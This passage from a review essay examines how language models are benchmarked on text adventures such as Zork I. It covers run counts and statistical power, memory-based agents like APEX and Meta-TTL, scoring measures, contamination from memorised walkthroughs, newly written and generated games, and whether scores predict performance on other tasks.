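Entropic Thoughts tuned its prompt on Claude 4 Sonnet, which may have helped that model. On the first four games, which included the one used for tuning, Sonnet tied for the highest average of the 17 models. On three further games it had the lowest average of the five models tested, 19% against 24% to 26% for the others. Its coefficient fell from +0.09 to +0.02 when all seven games were counted. The writer thinks the new games diluted the effect of the tuning. That is plausible, but a gap of five to seven points, with one run on each of three games, could easily be due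 to chance.

A detailed prompt may also favour weaker models. Entropic Thoughts prompts the model for its goals and unsolved puzzles at every turn, and the writer suspects that this is why expensive models barely beat cheaper ones from the same family. Even the short standard prompt in TALES may suit some models better than others. Evaluators should tune any prompt on games outside the test. To measure the bias, they could tune a separate prompt for each of two models, then run both models with both prompts.

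### How many runs and games a difference needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *Δ* points at the 5% level, each model needs about

*n* = 15.7 × *σ*² ÷ *Δ*²

runs, where 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². This reproduces the figures of Bjarnason and colleagues, who calculate that agents with a deviation of 1.5 points need 9 runs each to detect a difference of 2 points and 36 to detect 1 point. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. The table applies the formula to the games above.

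| What each run covers | Standard deviation | Runs per model to detect 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lost Pig* | 3 | 36 | 6 | 2 |
| *9:05* | 14 | 770 | 124 | 31 |
| *So Far* | 32 | 4,019 | 643 | 161 |
| All 54 Jericho games | 1.5 | 9 | 2 | 1 |

The smallest run counts are too low, because the formula assumes the evaluator already knows the standard deviation. The last row counts a pass through all 54 games as one run, so nine runs mean 486 playthroughs per model. Determining whether the action tool's 1.6-point difference was real would take about 15 passes in each format.

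Cui and colleagues suggest that three runs may be enough on a small budget. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, differences of about 3.4 points on Jericho can be reliably detected with three runs, and about 2.7 points with five. Either number of runs is enough to distinguish GPT-4o (5.6%) from o3 (15.7%), but not to rank most neighbouring models near the top of the table.

An evaluator who can afford 20 playthroughs per model also has to choose between more games and more runs of each. Suppose that single runs have a deviation of 12 points and that the true gap between two models varies from game to game with a deviation of 15. With *G* games and *r* runs of each, the standard error of the average gap is

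√((2 × 12² ÷ *r* + 15²) ÷ *G*).

Four games with five runs each give a standard error of 8.4 points, while 20 games with one run each give 5.1. Extra runs reduce only the first term inside the brackets, but extra games reduce the whole sum. If the evaluator only wants to know which model is better on four particular games, the variation between games drops out and both designs have a standard error of 3.8 points. For a claim about text adventures in general, adding games is better than repeating runs.

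## Testing agents that learn from repeated attempts

The repeated runs in the last section were independent, because the model began each one with no record of the others. People usually learn from earlier attempts. A player killed in the dark below the white house in *Zork I* starts again knowing where to find a lantern. Several research groups now test agents that keep something they have learned each time the game resets, and measure whether later attempts go better. A series of attempts at one game with a shared memory is called a session.

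The simplest memory is the full text of earlier attempts, but this soon becomes too long for a model to read. The Reflexion method has the model write a short note about what went wrong after each attempt, and adds these notes to later prompts. Zhang and Long (2025), in *Learning to Play Like Humans*, copied more of what human players do. Their agent keeps a map of rooms and objects, a list of verbs the parser has accepted, and short lessons that a model writes whenever the score changes. It plays each game ten times for 250 steps, and only the last three attempts count as the learned result.

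### How APEX works

Notes can also narrow an agent's play. In *APEX*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash explore a small maze 20 times. With Reflexion, the model settled into a corridor that led to a 40-point reward and never found the 80-point one. Without memory, it sometimes did. Li and colleagues call this exploration collapse. They also saw it in three text adventures, where Reflexion mostly had a higher average score than the memoryless model but a lower best score.

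Their method, APEX, keeps a record of what the agent hasn't tried. It builds a map of milestones, such as collecting the brass lantern, along with the commands that achieve each one and the milestones that must come first. A session works like this:

1. The program lists the milestones whose prerequisites the agent has met in this attempt, picks one, and puts it in the prompt.
2. The model plays until it reports that it has reached the milestone. If it spends more than 40 steps on a new milestone, or 20 on an old one, the program moves on. The attempt ends after 120 steps.
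3. The model summarises the attempt, including what failed and which exits or objects it noticed but left alone.
4. After every fifth attempt, the model uses the last five summaries to correct the map, for example by removing a prerequisite that turned out to be unnecessary.
5. The model divides the points earned among the milestones, and the program passes some of the credit back to the milestones that made them possible.
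6. The model proposes up to six new milestones based on things it noticed but never tried. This stops after attempt 30, so that the last attempts use what the agent already knows.

The credit for a milestone *v* in step 5 is

*G*(*v*) = *r*(*v*) + 0.6 × Σ *G*(*u*),

where *r*(*v*) is the points it earned and the sum covers the milestones *u* that it directly unlocked and that the agent went on to attempt. If a key earns nothing but opens a treasure room worth 10 points, the key gets a credit of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

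The program picks new milestones first. It then draws a random number for each of the others from a bell curve centred on the milestone's average credit, with a standard deviation of √(variance ÷ number of visits), and picks the milestone with the highest draw. Suppose milestone A's curve has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, while milestone B, with fewer visits, has a curve with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 5. The program picks B about 23% of the time. If further visits confirm that B is worth only 6, its curve narrows and the program mostly stops picking it.

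In *Pentari*, a game with 70 points, step 6 added the milestone of opening a chest the agent had come across but never deliberately tried to open, and the average score rose from 28 to 43. Removing step 6 lowered the end-of-session score from 46 to 24 in *Pentari* and from 29 to 5 (of 100) in *Zork: The Undiscovered Underground* (*ZTUU*). Updating the map after every attempt also did harm, leaving the model with 34.6 points on *Zork I*, compared with 39.8 with no memory.

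### What the other methods keep and change

EvoTest, a 2025 method, has a second model read each transcript and revise the player's whole configuration: its prompt, its memory of useful commands, its settings and its tools. All four newer tests below include it as a competing method.

The method in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, JitRL for short, leaves the prompt mostly alone and changes the odds of each command. After each attempt, a model rates every command, and the program adds to each rating half of the next one, a quarter of the one after that, and so on. This total is the command's return. At each step of later attempts, the program looks up ten similar past situations and calculates

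*A* = (average return of this command there) − (average return of all commands there).

It then adds a multiple of *A* to the model's own preference for the command. In the Loud Room in *Zork I*, noise keeps the player from taking a visible platinum bar. The untrained preferences were 0.92 for taking the bar and 0.30 for typing "echo", which quiets the room. With memory, they became 0.42 and 1.50.

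Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2026) adjust the odds in a similar way with EARN, the method in *Actions Should Earn Their Credit*. They argue that ordinary credit keeps rewarding an agent for the same early points. EARN gives a credit of 0.02 to a command that brings the score to a level the agent has repeatedly reached, and a credit of 1 to one that takes it beyond that level. It also stores the best route it has found. In the last four attempts, it replays that route without calling the model for as long as the game's situation matches the recorded one.

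*META-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has GPT-5 rewrite the player's entire prompt after each attempt. It also trains the instructions GPT-5 follows for these rewrites, by trying successive versions on training games and keeping a new version only if it produced better sessions. The final instructions include advice such as keeping the opening that already earns points and testing one new idea at a time.

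| Method | What it keeps | Jericho games | Attempts × steps | Player model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX | Map of milestones, general lessons | 9 | 50 × 120 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| JitRL | Situations, commands and their returns | 3 | 50 × 60 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Meta-TTL | A prompt that GPT-5 rewrites | 6 | 6 × 50 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| EARN | Command credits and one route | 5 | 30 × 30, 50 × 50 and 70 × 70 | Gemma 4 31B |

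### Scoring a session

Lou and colleagues describe one Meta-TTL session on *Balances*, a spell-casting game that was not among the training games. The scores over six attempts were 10, 15, 15, 15, 20 and 25, out of a maximum of 51.

In the first attempt, the player earned 5 points for examining some furniture and 5 for examining some oats, then wandered. GPT-5 put those two commands at the start of the next prompt and suggested using a spell to give a nearby horse wings. The horse flew the player across a chasm for another 5 points. The third and fourth attempts failed at a puzzle with a pair of scales but still scored 15 because they began with the same reliable commands. In the fifth, the player balanced the scales by swapping a bronze coin for a silver one, turned a snake into daffodils and took the cube it was guarding. In the sixth, using the wing spell on a tortoise revealed a scroll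 worth 5 points.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempt | 100 ÷ 6 | 16.7 | 33% |
| Last attempt | – | 25 | 49% |
| Best attempt | – | 25 | 49% |
| Weighted area under the learning curve | (1×10 + 2×15 + 3×15 + 4×15 + 5×20 + 6×25) ÷ 21 | 18.8 | 37% |

The learning curve plots the score against the attempt number. Lou and colleagues report the weighted area under this curve as a fraction, which is 0.37 here. It counts the second attempt twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. If the same scores had come in reverse order, the average would still be 16.7, but the weighted area would fall to 0.28.

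Over five sessions on *Balances*, Meta-TTL averaged 13.67 points with a weighted area of 0.292, compared with 7.33 points and 0.142 for the same player without memory.

Each measure has a weakness. The average includes the early attempts, so it penalises an agent that explores first and scores later. The last attempt is a single noisy result. On *Zork I* with 70 attempts, JitRL scored 55 in the last attempt but averaged 41 over the last four, according to Sun and colleagues. The best score can rise through luck alone as the number of attempts grows. A memoryless agent with a 5% chance of finding a treasure in any attempt has a 26% chance of finding it at least once in 6 attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

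A method can also suit the measure its developers chose to evaluate it. Sun and colleagues score EARN on its last four attempts, when it replays its best route. With 50 attempts, each of those four matched the session's best score in all five games, so the measure became close to a best-attempt score. Meta-TTL's trained instructions give the weighted area as the goal, which may explain why they favour early, reliable points.

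### Scores with and without memory

Li and colleagues report the average of the last five attempts out of 50. The table includes the memoryless agent, which used the same model:

| Game | Maximum | No memory | Reflexion | EvoTest | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zork I* | 350 | 39.8 | 59.8 | 42.0 | 73.0 |
| *Zork III* | 7 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| *Balances* | 51 | 11.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 23.0 |
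| *Temple* | 35 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 20.8 |
| *Pentari* | 70 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 46.0 |
| *Ludicorp* | 150 | 13.6 | 35.0 | 48.0 | 58.8 |
| *Deephome* | 300 | 17.2 | 29.6 | 56.8 | 103.4 |
| *Detective* | 360 | 70.0 | 144.0 | 314.0 | 322.0 |
| *ZTUU* | 100 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |

The average normalised score is about 15% with no memory, 24% with Reflexion, 33% with EvoTest and 50% with APEX. The gap between no memory and APEX is too large to be luck. Smaller gaps are less certain, because the published standard deviations appear to measure the spread of five attempts within one session. Those attempts share a memory, so a lucky discovery early in the session raises the later scores too. Measuring the variation properly takes several complete sessions per game, as Lou and colleagues ran.

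The other groups' results on *Zork I* show how much the set-up matters. All figures are points out of 350.

| Method | Li and colleagues, last 5 of 50 attempts | Lou and colleagues, average of 6 | *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, average of 50 | Sun and colleagues, last 4 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 39.8 | 39.8 | 8.5 | – |
| Reflexion | 59.8 | 41.5 | 26.1 | 2.5 |
| EvoTest | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.8 | 41.0 |
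| The group's own method | 73.0 | 50.3 | 53.0 | 54.0 |

Reflexion's scores ranged from 2.5 to 59.8, depending on the model, the step limit and the measure. Without memory, the score rose from 8.5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 39.8 with Gemini 3 Flash. The newer model without memory did better than the older one with Reflexion, even in Lou and colleagues' test, where attempts were ten steps shorter. A score of 39.8 is still only about what a competent player earns in the first fifteen commands.

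### Why these scores don't belong beside a single run

In TALES, Claude Opus 5 averaged 32.2% on *Zork I* in runs of 100 steps. APEX's 73 points are 20.9% of the maximum score. These results can't be used to compare the methods, or even the models, because the conditions differed. APEX used a weaker model, but it had 20 more steps per attempt and had already played 5,400 steps of the same game before its last five attempts.

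Practice changes what the score measures. In *Detective*, Gemini 3 Flash earned 70 of 360 points without memory and 322 at the end of the APEX session. By then it knew where the points were, so it was closer to following a walkthrough than to exploring an unfamiliar game. Only the first attempt of a session resembles an ordinary run, and comparing the two still requires the same model, step limit and information about commands. JitRL does not meet the last condition because its player must choose from the game's list of admissible actions.

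Before the test sessions, Lou and colleagues used between 205 and 350 training sessions on each of three benchmarks to develop Meta-TTL's instructions. Three of their six test games were also training games, so the results on the other three are better evidence that the method transfers to new games. GEPA, a rival method, produced instructions full of facts about *Detective*, including which restaurant is fatal to enter. Such facts can raise the score on *Detective* but don't help in a new game.

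### Measuring what the memory adds

The basic test is to run the same model with the memory switched off and everything else unchanged, including the prompt, step limit, number of attempts and any list of commands. APEX's prompt warns about loops, so the memoryless agent should get the same warning. On *Zork I*, the memory added 33 points for APEX, 44.5 for JitRL and 10.5 for Meta-TTL, each with its own model and measure. EARN's contribution is unknown because Sun and colleagues didn't include a memoryless agent.

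Removing one part of a method at a time helps show what each part contributes. Lou and colleagues also tested a version of their method in which GPT-5 rewrote the prompt but followed untrained instructions. On the three new games, this raised the weighted area from 0.228 with no memory to 0.286, and training the instructions raised it to 0.414. When Sun and colleagues removed route replay from EARN in sessions of 30 attempts, its score on *ZTUU* fell from 20.8 to 12.0.

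Two further comparisons would make these tests more convincing. The first is to give the memoryless agent the same token budget. A Meta-TTL session used 364,000 tokens and a memoryless one 196,000, so the memoryless agent could have played about eleven attempts instead of six. That wouldn't raise its average score, but it could raise its best. The second is to let the memoryless agent play most of the session, then replay the commands from its best attempt at the end. This would show how much of a late score comes from learning and how much from keeping a lucky find. None of the four tests includes this replay comparison, which would work best with a fixed game seed.

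### Bare models and equipped agents

Researchers disagree about which of the two scores matters more. Those who favor the bare model argue that it isolates what people usually want to compare. Cui and colleagues ask for a plain-harness score for this reason, and *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* treats the memoryless agent as a performance floor. Memory systems also have many settings, such as how often to revise the map, which a research group can tune until its own method wins. A bare model leaves less room for that, and other groups can reproduce its score more easily.

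People who deploy agents usually give them notes, files and tools. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* compares an agent without memory to a new employee who gets no training on the job and keeps making the same mistakes. A test that wipes the agent's memory after every attempt leaves out an ability its users depend on, and it may underrate models that are good at using notes.

Testing with or without memory can change which model looks better. Li and colleagues tried APEX with two other models. On *Zork I*, GPT-5 mini scored 35.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 30.0 without memory, but with APEX DeepSeek led 64.4 to 59.8. On *ZTUU*, GPT-5 mini led 5.0 to 0.0 without memory but trailed 19.2 to 29.0 with APEX. These are probably single sessions, so the reversals could be partly chance, but a model's score without memory is a poor guide to how much it will gain from memory.

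The bare score is the right starting point for a claim about a model. The equipped score is more relevant to a claim about an agent that someone will use, but it should be reported with the bare score, because a buyer needs both to tell whether to pay for the memory system or wait for the next model.

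## Memorised walkthroughs, new games and what a score shows

A language model may know how to score points in a text adventure before its first attempt, because people have posted walkthroughs and transcripts of many of these games online, and companies train models on large parts of the internet. When a test's content appears in the training data, researchers call it contamination. Contamination makes a score hard to interpret, since a model that remembers a solution and a model that works it out can type the same commands.

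### What models know before they start

The clearest sign of contamination was in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary for the first step of *Zork I*, which included the words "I know the classic walkthrough". Cui and colleagues think the newest models certainly know a lot about the Jericho games in general.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output contained weaker evidence of memorisation. When its sword glowed blue in *Zork I*, its reasoning described the danger as "likely something from Zork lore (like a grue)", although the game's text hadn't mentioned grues. That shows knowledge of the series but not of the solution. The guess was probably wrong, because the sword warns of enemies such as the troll.

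Gemini 2.5 Pro never entered a command in Affine Layer's test on *Zork I*. Given the game's opening, it returned an empty response labelled "RECITATION", which Google uses for output it blocks for resembling existing text too closely. The model may have been about to repeat something from its training data, or it may have been copying the manual and full guide that Affine Layer had put in the prompt.

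Asking a model questions about a game is a more systematic check. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a test built on graphical adventure games, asked two models about specific situations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no sign of knowing the games, while GPT-4o showed contamination and invented details in 3 of 10 questions. In one case GPT-4o knew what the game contained but didn't take the matching action when it played, which *FlashAdventure* calls a knowing-doing gap, a term from BALROG. GPT-4o also played worse overall than Claude. Ten questions is a small sample, and a model that can't answer a question might still recall the solution once it sees the right room.

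The gap undermines an argument in *Playing With AI*. Gerrits couldn't rule out contamination, but he thought the chatbots' low scores on *Zork I* suggested there was little or none. A model can know a game and still play it badly, so a low score is poor evidence of ignorance. One of his transcripts suggests some contamination. On entering the maze, Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned that the maze "has a specific solution", then proposed dropping items to mark its path or trying directions systematically. As Gerrits points out, it would have needed neither if it had known the solution. The model may have known that a published solution existed but not remembered the steps.

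### Why knowing the solution was not enough

Older models were presumably trained on much the same walkthroughs as Astra, but they still failed. OpenAI's o3 earned 20.9% of the points in *Zork I* in 1,000 steps.

Affine Layer's test shows that a player can fail even when it has the solution. Because contamination is hard to avoid, Affine Layer gave every player the same guide, which should make differences in memory matter less. o3-mini found a rainbow and yelled at it to make a pot of gold appear, although the guide places the pot at the other end. o1 followed the guide well until it had the painting, but then wandered underground instead of climbing back to the house, picking up treasures until it could carry no more.

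Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the guide closely, but it had taken the leaflet from the mailbox at the start, and the extra item kept it from climbing the chimney back to the house. The run failed as a result. Affine Layer then added an instruction to drop the leaflet and ran the model a few more times. The best of these runs scored 98 points, more than any other model had scored at the time, but Affine Layer left it out of the results because it was cherry-picked.

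Claude Opus 4.5 had trouble with the same chimney in one of Gerrits's runs. It dropped a painting and a bag to climb it, and arrived at the trophy case with no treasure to put in it. It then went back down through the trap door, which shut behind it again.

A walkthrough gives the right commands for one particular sequence of positions. After a lost fight or a theft, the player is in a position the walkthrough doesn't cover, and typing the next command may make things worse. In the comments under *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, the independent researcher Derek James offers two other guesses about why models fail at *Zork* despite all the walkthroughs online. The walkthroughs may be sparse in the training data, or models may struggle to turn a description of someone else's play into their own actions. Affine Layer's results count against the first guess as a full explanation,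 because its models had a guide in the prompt.

Cui and colleagues credit Astra's gains to its ability to return to a remembered sequence after a setback, which they call "something akin to planning recovery". This explanation fits the leaflet story, but they based it on reading transcripts and didn't vary how much a model remembered or how often its plan went wrong. Astra also played at a higher reasoning effort than most earlier models.

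Recovery from death also can't explain the best result on *Zork I*. Claude Opus 5.5 earned all 350 points in each of its five runs, and a death loses the player 10 points that can't be regained, so it must have reached the full score without dying. It may have recovered from smaller mishaps or had few of them. A more direct test of recovery would start several models in the same bad position, such as at the foot of the chimney with too much to carry up it, give them the same walkthrough in the prompt, and count how many get back to the route.

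### Famous and obscure games after 500 steps

If the high scores come from memorisation, models should do best on the games that people have written most about. Cui and colleagues publish the scores of Astra and Opus 5.5 on each game after 500 steps, so we can test this.

Agents score high on short games whether or not the games are famous, so a simple comparison of famous and obscure games would be misleading. Astra averaged 100% on *Pentari*, a short, little-known game, and 39.5% on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, one of Infocom's best sellers. The table therefore sorts the 54 games by the step at which the walkthrough reaches its highest score, and splits the longest games by how well known they are. The last three columns show average percentage scores after 500 steps.

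| Walkthrough's highest score comes | Games | Walkthrough | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By step 100 | 21 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 82.1 |
| In steps 101–200 | 8 | 98.0 | 74.1 | 68.6 |
| After step 200: *Zork I* and *Colossal Cave Adventure* | 2 | 100.0 | 87.4 | 99.8 |
| After step 200: other Infocom games | 13 | 98.3 | 41.4 | 30.4 |
| After step 200: all other games | 10 | 81.3 | 25.1 | 20.8 |

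Opus 5.5 scored 100% on *Zork I* and 99.6% on *Colossal Cave*, probably the two most written-about text adventures. Its next best result among the 25 long games was 57.2% on *Seastalker*, which Infocom wrote for younger players. Astra's scores fall off less sharply, from 89.1% on *Colossal Cave* and 85.7% on *Zork I* to 82.0% on *Seastalker* and 59.8% on *Infidel*. Opus 5.5's gap of more than 40 points is hard to explain unless memory played some part.

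*Zork II* has the same authors as *Zork I* and a shorter walkthrough, yet Astra scored only 56.9% on it and Opus 5.5 scored 41.0%. This also suggests memorisation, but many players consider *Zork II* harder, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

Below the top two, a game's fame seems to matter less. Scores were higher on the 13 other Infocom games than on the remaining ten, but four of those ten are so long that even following the walkthrough earns less than 75% of the points in 500 steps. A fairer comparison uses the nine games whose walkthroughs reach the full score between steps 301 and 400. Excluding *Zork I*, Astra averaged 40.3% on the four Infocom games and 34.4% on the four others (*Deephome*, *Goldilocks is a FOX!*, *Return to Karn* and *Ludicorp*), while Opus 5.5 averaged 33.7% on the Infocom games and 35.2% on the others. Neither difference means much with only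 four games in each group.

Astra also did badly on two of the games hobbyists admire most, scoring 7.3% on *Curses* and 22.0% on *Anchorhead*. Both models got stuck at about 10% in Infocom's *Sorcerer*, which has an early lock whose combination depends on a code wheel from the original box. TALES doesn't supply these printed extras, so a player would have to remember what was on the wheel. The missing wheel may explain the low *Sorcerer* scores better than poor planning does.

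The comparison also uses a game's publisher as a crude proxy for how much text about the game a model has read. Even the obscure games have public walkthroughs, since Jericho comes with one for each of its games. A better study would ask each model to write out a game's solution before playing, then check whether the accuracy of that solution predicts the score.

Scores also depend on the rules of play. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished *Infidel* with all 400 points and *Colossal Cave* with all 350 during a four-day event in June. The newer Opus 5.5 averaged 6.0% on *Infidel* in TALES. The event's organisers banned code and solvers but couldn't stop a model from remembering a solution. The agents also had days to play and could switch games when one went badly. A language model wrote the summary, which carries a warning about possible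 inaccuracies, so it is weak evidence.

### A little-known game

Cui and colleagues used *Break-In*, a less documented game outside TALES, to see whether a model could discover solutions rather than recall them. GPT-6 Astra played it once for 500 steps with the game's hints disabled.

In one puzzle, a cockerel guards a chicken coop. At step 177, Astra connected the bird with a red hat, reasoning that "a rooster has a red comb that stands out". It put on the hat at step 217. At step 231, the cockerel looked closely at Astra's head and let Astra into the coop.

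Cui and colleagues argue that recalling a walkthrough can't show this kind of abstraction. The order of events supports their argument, because the reasoning came 40 steps before the model put on the hat. But "less documented" doesn't mean undocumented, and a model that had read the solution could have produced the same reasoning. They also describe only one puzzle from a single run, so Astra can probably solve such a puzzle, but the example doesn't show how often.

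They expect the supply of little-known games to run out. Once people publish transcripts of an obscure game, later models can train on them. TALES adds to the problem by publishing its own runs, since the commands from a winning run are a walkthrough.

### A newly written game

Derek James wrote a new game in April 2026, partly to be sure that no model had trained on it. It has ten rooms, and the player must find three keys to unlock the final door. The hardest puzzle involves a rotating room with two openings. The player finds a handle, fits it to a crank two rooms away from the rotating room, and turns the crank until an opening lines up with a neighbouring doorway. A diagram beside the crank shows the open directions in green.

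In June, James (2026) reported in *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* that every model he had tried, up to Claude Opus 4.8, struggled with this puzzle. Some treated the diagram as the thing to solve, and others thought the crank changed the exits of the room they were standing in. When the diagram showed south in green, the models almost always looked for a new door south of them. The open passage was the one leading north from the foyer, which lies south of the rotating room. Some agents got through by luck without understanding why.

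About two months later, Claude Opus 5 finished the whole game in 76 turns, compared with 48 for a perfect game, as James (2026) reported in *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*. The model first guessed that the crank turned the foyer, but it went there and found nothing changed. It then guessed that the crank opened a lock elsewhere. On the way back from checking the lock, it noticed the open passage north and correctly recorded what the crank did. Later it had seven failed turns and three wrong ideas before it worked out how to use a magnifying glass.

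James checked that no hints had leaked between the parts of his system, and he took the model's wrong guesses as further evidence that it hadn't known the answer. The wrong guesses are the stronger evidence, because the check couldn't show what was in the training data, and his earlier public posts had described the crank and the diagram. A model trained on the June post would be unlikely to have guessed that the crank turned the foyer.

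The result is also a single success on a single game, and James had spent four months improving the harness on that game, including changes the night before. The harness gave the model a map and a chart of causes and effects, and made it state and revise its guesses at every step. Some of the improvement since June may therefore come from the harness. Claude Fable 5 had worked out the rotating room in two of three trials without finishing the game, which suggests that the models had improved too. Running Opus 4.8 in the final harness, and Opus 5 in a plain one, would help separate the two causes.

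### Generated and renamed worlds

A program can produce new games much faster than a person can write them. In *Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Table, Book on Shelf* (February 2025), Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen tested models on AdventureGame, which has 128 generated household tasks. In each task, the player has 50 turns to deliver three objects to the right places and type "done". In the harder half, the objects start inside closed containers, farther from where they belong.

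OpenAI's o3-mini solved 73.4% of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 28.1%. Llama 3.1 405B failed to finish 28.9% of its runs because it broke the required output format or ran out of turns, problems that had little to do with the chores. These models are old, and newer ones would probably do much better, as they have on TextWorld.

No model can have memorised the layout of a house that a program has just generated. But these tasks use ordinary names, so a model can still guess that a plate is in the kitchen. A person would use the same general knowledge, but it means the task requires less exploration than an unfamiliar world would. Generated chores also contain nothing like the cockerel and the red hat.

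Evaluators could combine the two approaches by renaming the contents of a human-written game. If a model does much worse on a renamed *Zork I*, memory probably helped it with the original. But calling the lantern a "blicket" removes both the recognisable text and the clue that the object gives light, so the score could fall for either reason. Replacing the lantern with a miner's lamp and changing the map would better isolate the effect of memory.

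Cui and colleagues suggest having one model write new games for another to play, with a person checking the games first. This would provide a continuing supply of new games, and the person could reject any that make no sense or can't be won. But the writing model may still reuse stock puzzles that the playing model has seen many times.

### Do models monitor their own thinking?

In February 2026, Gerrits concluded from chatbots' poor play of *Zork I* that language models have very limited metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking and notice when a strategy is failing. ChatGPT went back to the empty mailbox several times, and all the chatbots repeated mistakes. Gerrits thought larger models and more training data probably wouldn't remove these limits, because the models may process information in a fundamentally different way from people.

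Scores have since risen sharply. Gerrits's best configurations earned about 75 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 earned all 350 with the same limit of 500 commands. Gerrits ended a run when the player died and TALES doesn't, but that can't explain the difference, because Opus 5.5 didn't die.

A perfect game of *Zork I* is weak evidence of self-monitoring if the model was following a remembered route. Games in which models had less to remember are more informative. Opus 5 dropped two wrong theories about the crank, though its harness forced it to review them. But in its first 100 steps of the Jericho games, Opus 5.5 repeated itself and lost track of objects about as often as older models.

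Gerrits's own runs also contain some evidence against his view. Only Claude used the option to give up, and it did so when it seemed to be stuck in a loop. A player has to notice that it is stuck before it can give up. Repeating a failed command doesn't prove that a model hasn't noticed the failure, because it may have run out of better ideas.

Another of his claims, that models don't learn from one run to the next, has held up better. Epoch AI had models repeatedly play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, and found little evidence of improvement as of July (*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, 2026). The agents in the last section improved between attempts, but most relied on special programs to store and select what they had learned. Gerrits's chatbots could at most look back at earlier chats.

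The general claim that models lack metacognition is therefore too strong, but the evidence against it comes from a handful of runs. Gerrits had no human players for comparison and offered his findings as questions for further study. James was similarly pessimistic in June, writing that he had reached the limit for his game, but Opus 5 solved it about two months later. Failure at text adventures describes current models reasonably well, but it has been a poor guide to what later models can do.

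### Do the scores predict performance on other tasks?

Cui and colleagues argue that the failures they detect also occur in other kinds of work. A coding agent can rerun a command that has already failed or try to read a file it has just deleted. A web agent can forget that its own click changed the page. These are close parallels, but they show only that the same kinds of mistake are possible. A model that rarely makes them in text games may still make them in other work.

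TALES reports correlations only within its own suite, such as the one between Simon Says and the total score. None of the other studies described so far compares models' text-adventure scores with their results on outside tasks such as programming or office work. Jordan and colleagues cite earlier work in which skills learned in text-only games carried over to simulated physical environments, but that work is about training and doesn't show that a high score predicts success elsewhere.

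Two text-game tests can rank the same models differently. Nine of the models that Jordan and colleagues tested also have full TALES scores. The Spearman correlation between the share of AdventureGame tasks these models solved and their TALES totals is only 0.43. Nearly all the disagreement comes from o3-mini, which ranked first on AdventureGame and eighth on TALES. Without it, the correlation is 0.88. o3-mini solved 73.4% of the household tasks in AdventureGame but only 11.7% of those in ALFWorld, which answers every error with "Nothing happens". The two research groups may also have used different reasoning settings. If the wording of error messages can change a model's score this much, evaluators should be careful about using game scores to predict performance on a different kind of work.

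Affine Layer proposes another way to connect games with general ability. It would give a model and a person the same information and compare their results, averaged over all the tasks of interest. The less special help a model needs to match the person, the more general its ability. On *Zork I*, GPT-5.4 Pro almost reached the end of the game, which the person finished. But that was one run against one person in one game, and the proposal depends on averaging over many tasks.

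A useful study of whether text-adventure scores predict performance on other tasks would also need to compare models of similar strength. As with Simon Says, almost any two tests can correlate when the models vary widely in strength. The harder question is whether, of two models with equal scores on general tests, the better text-adventure player is also the better programmer or office assistant. Researchers could start with the 76 configurations in TALES, many of which already have published scores on other benchmarks.
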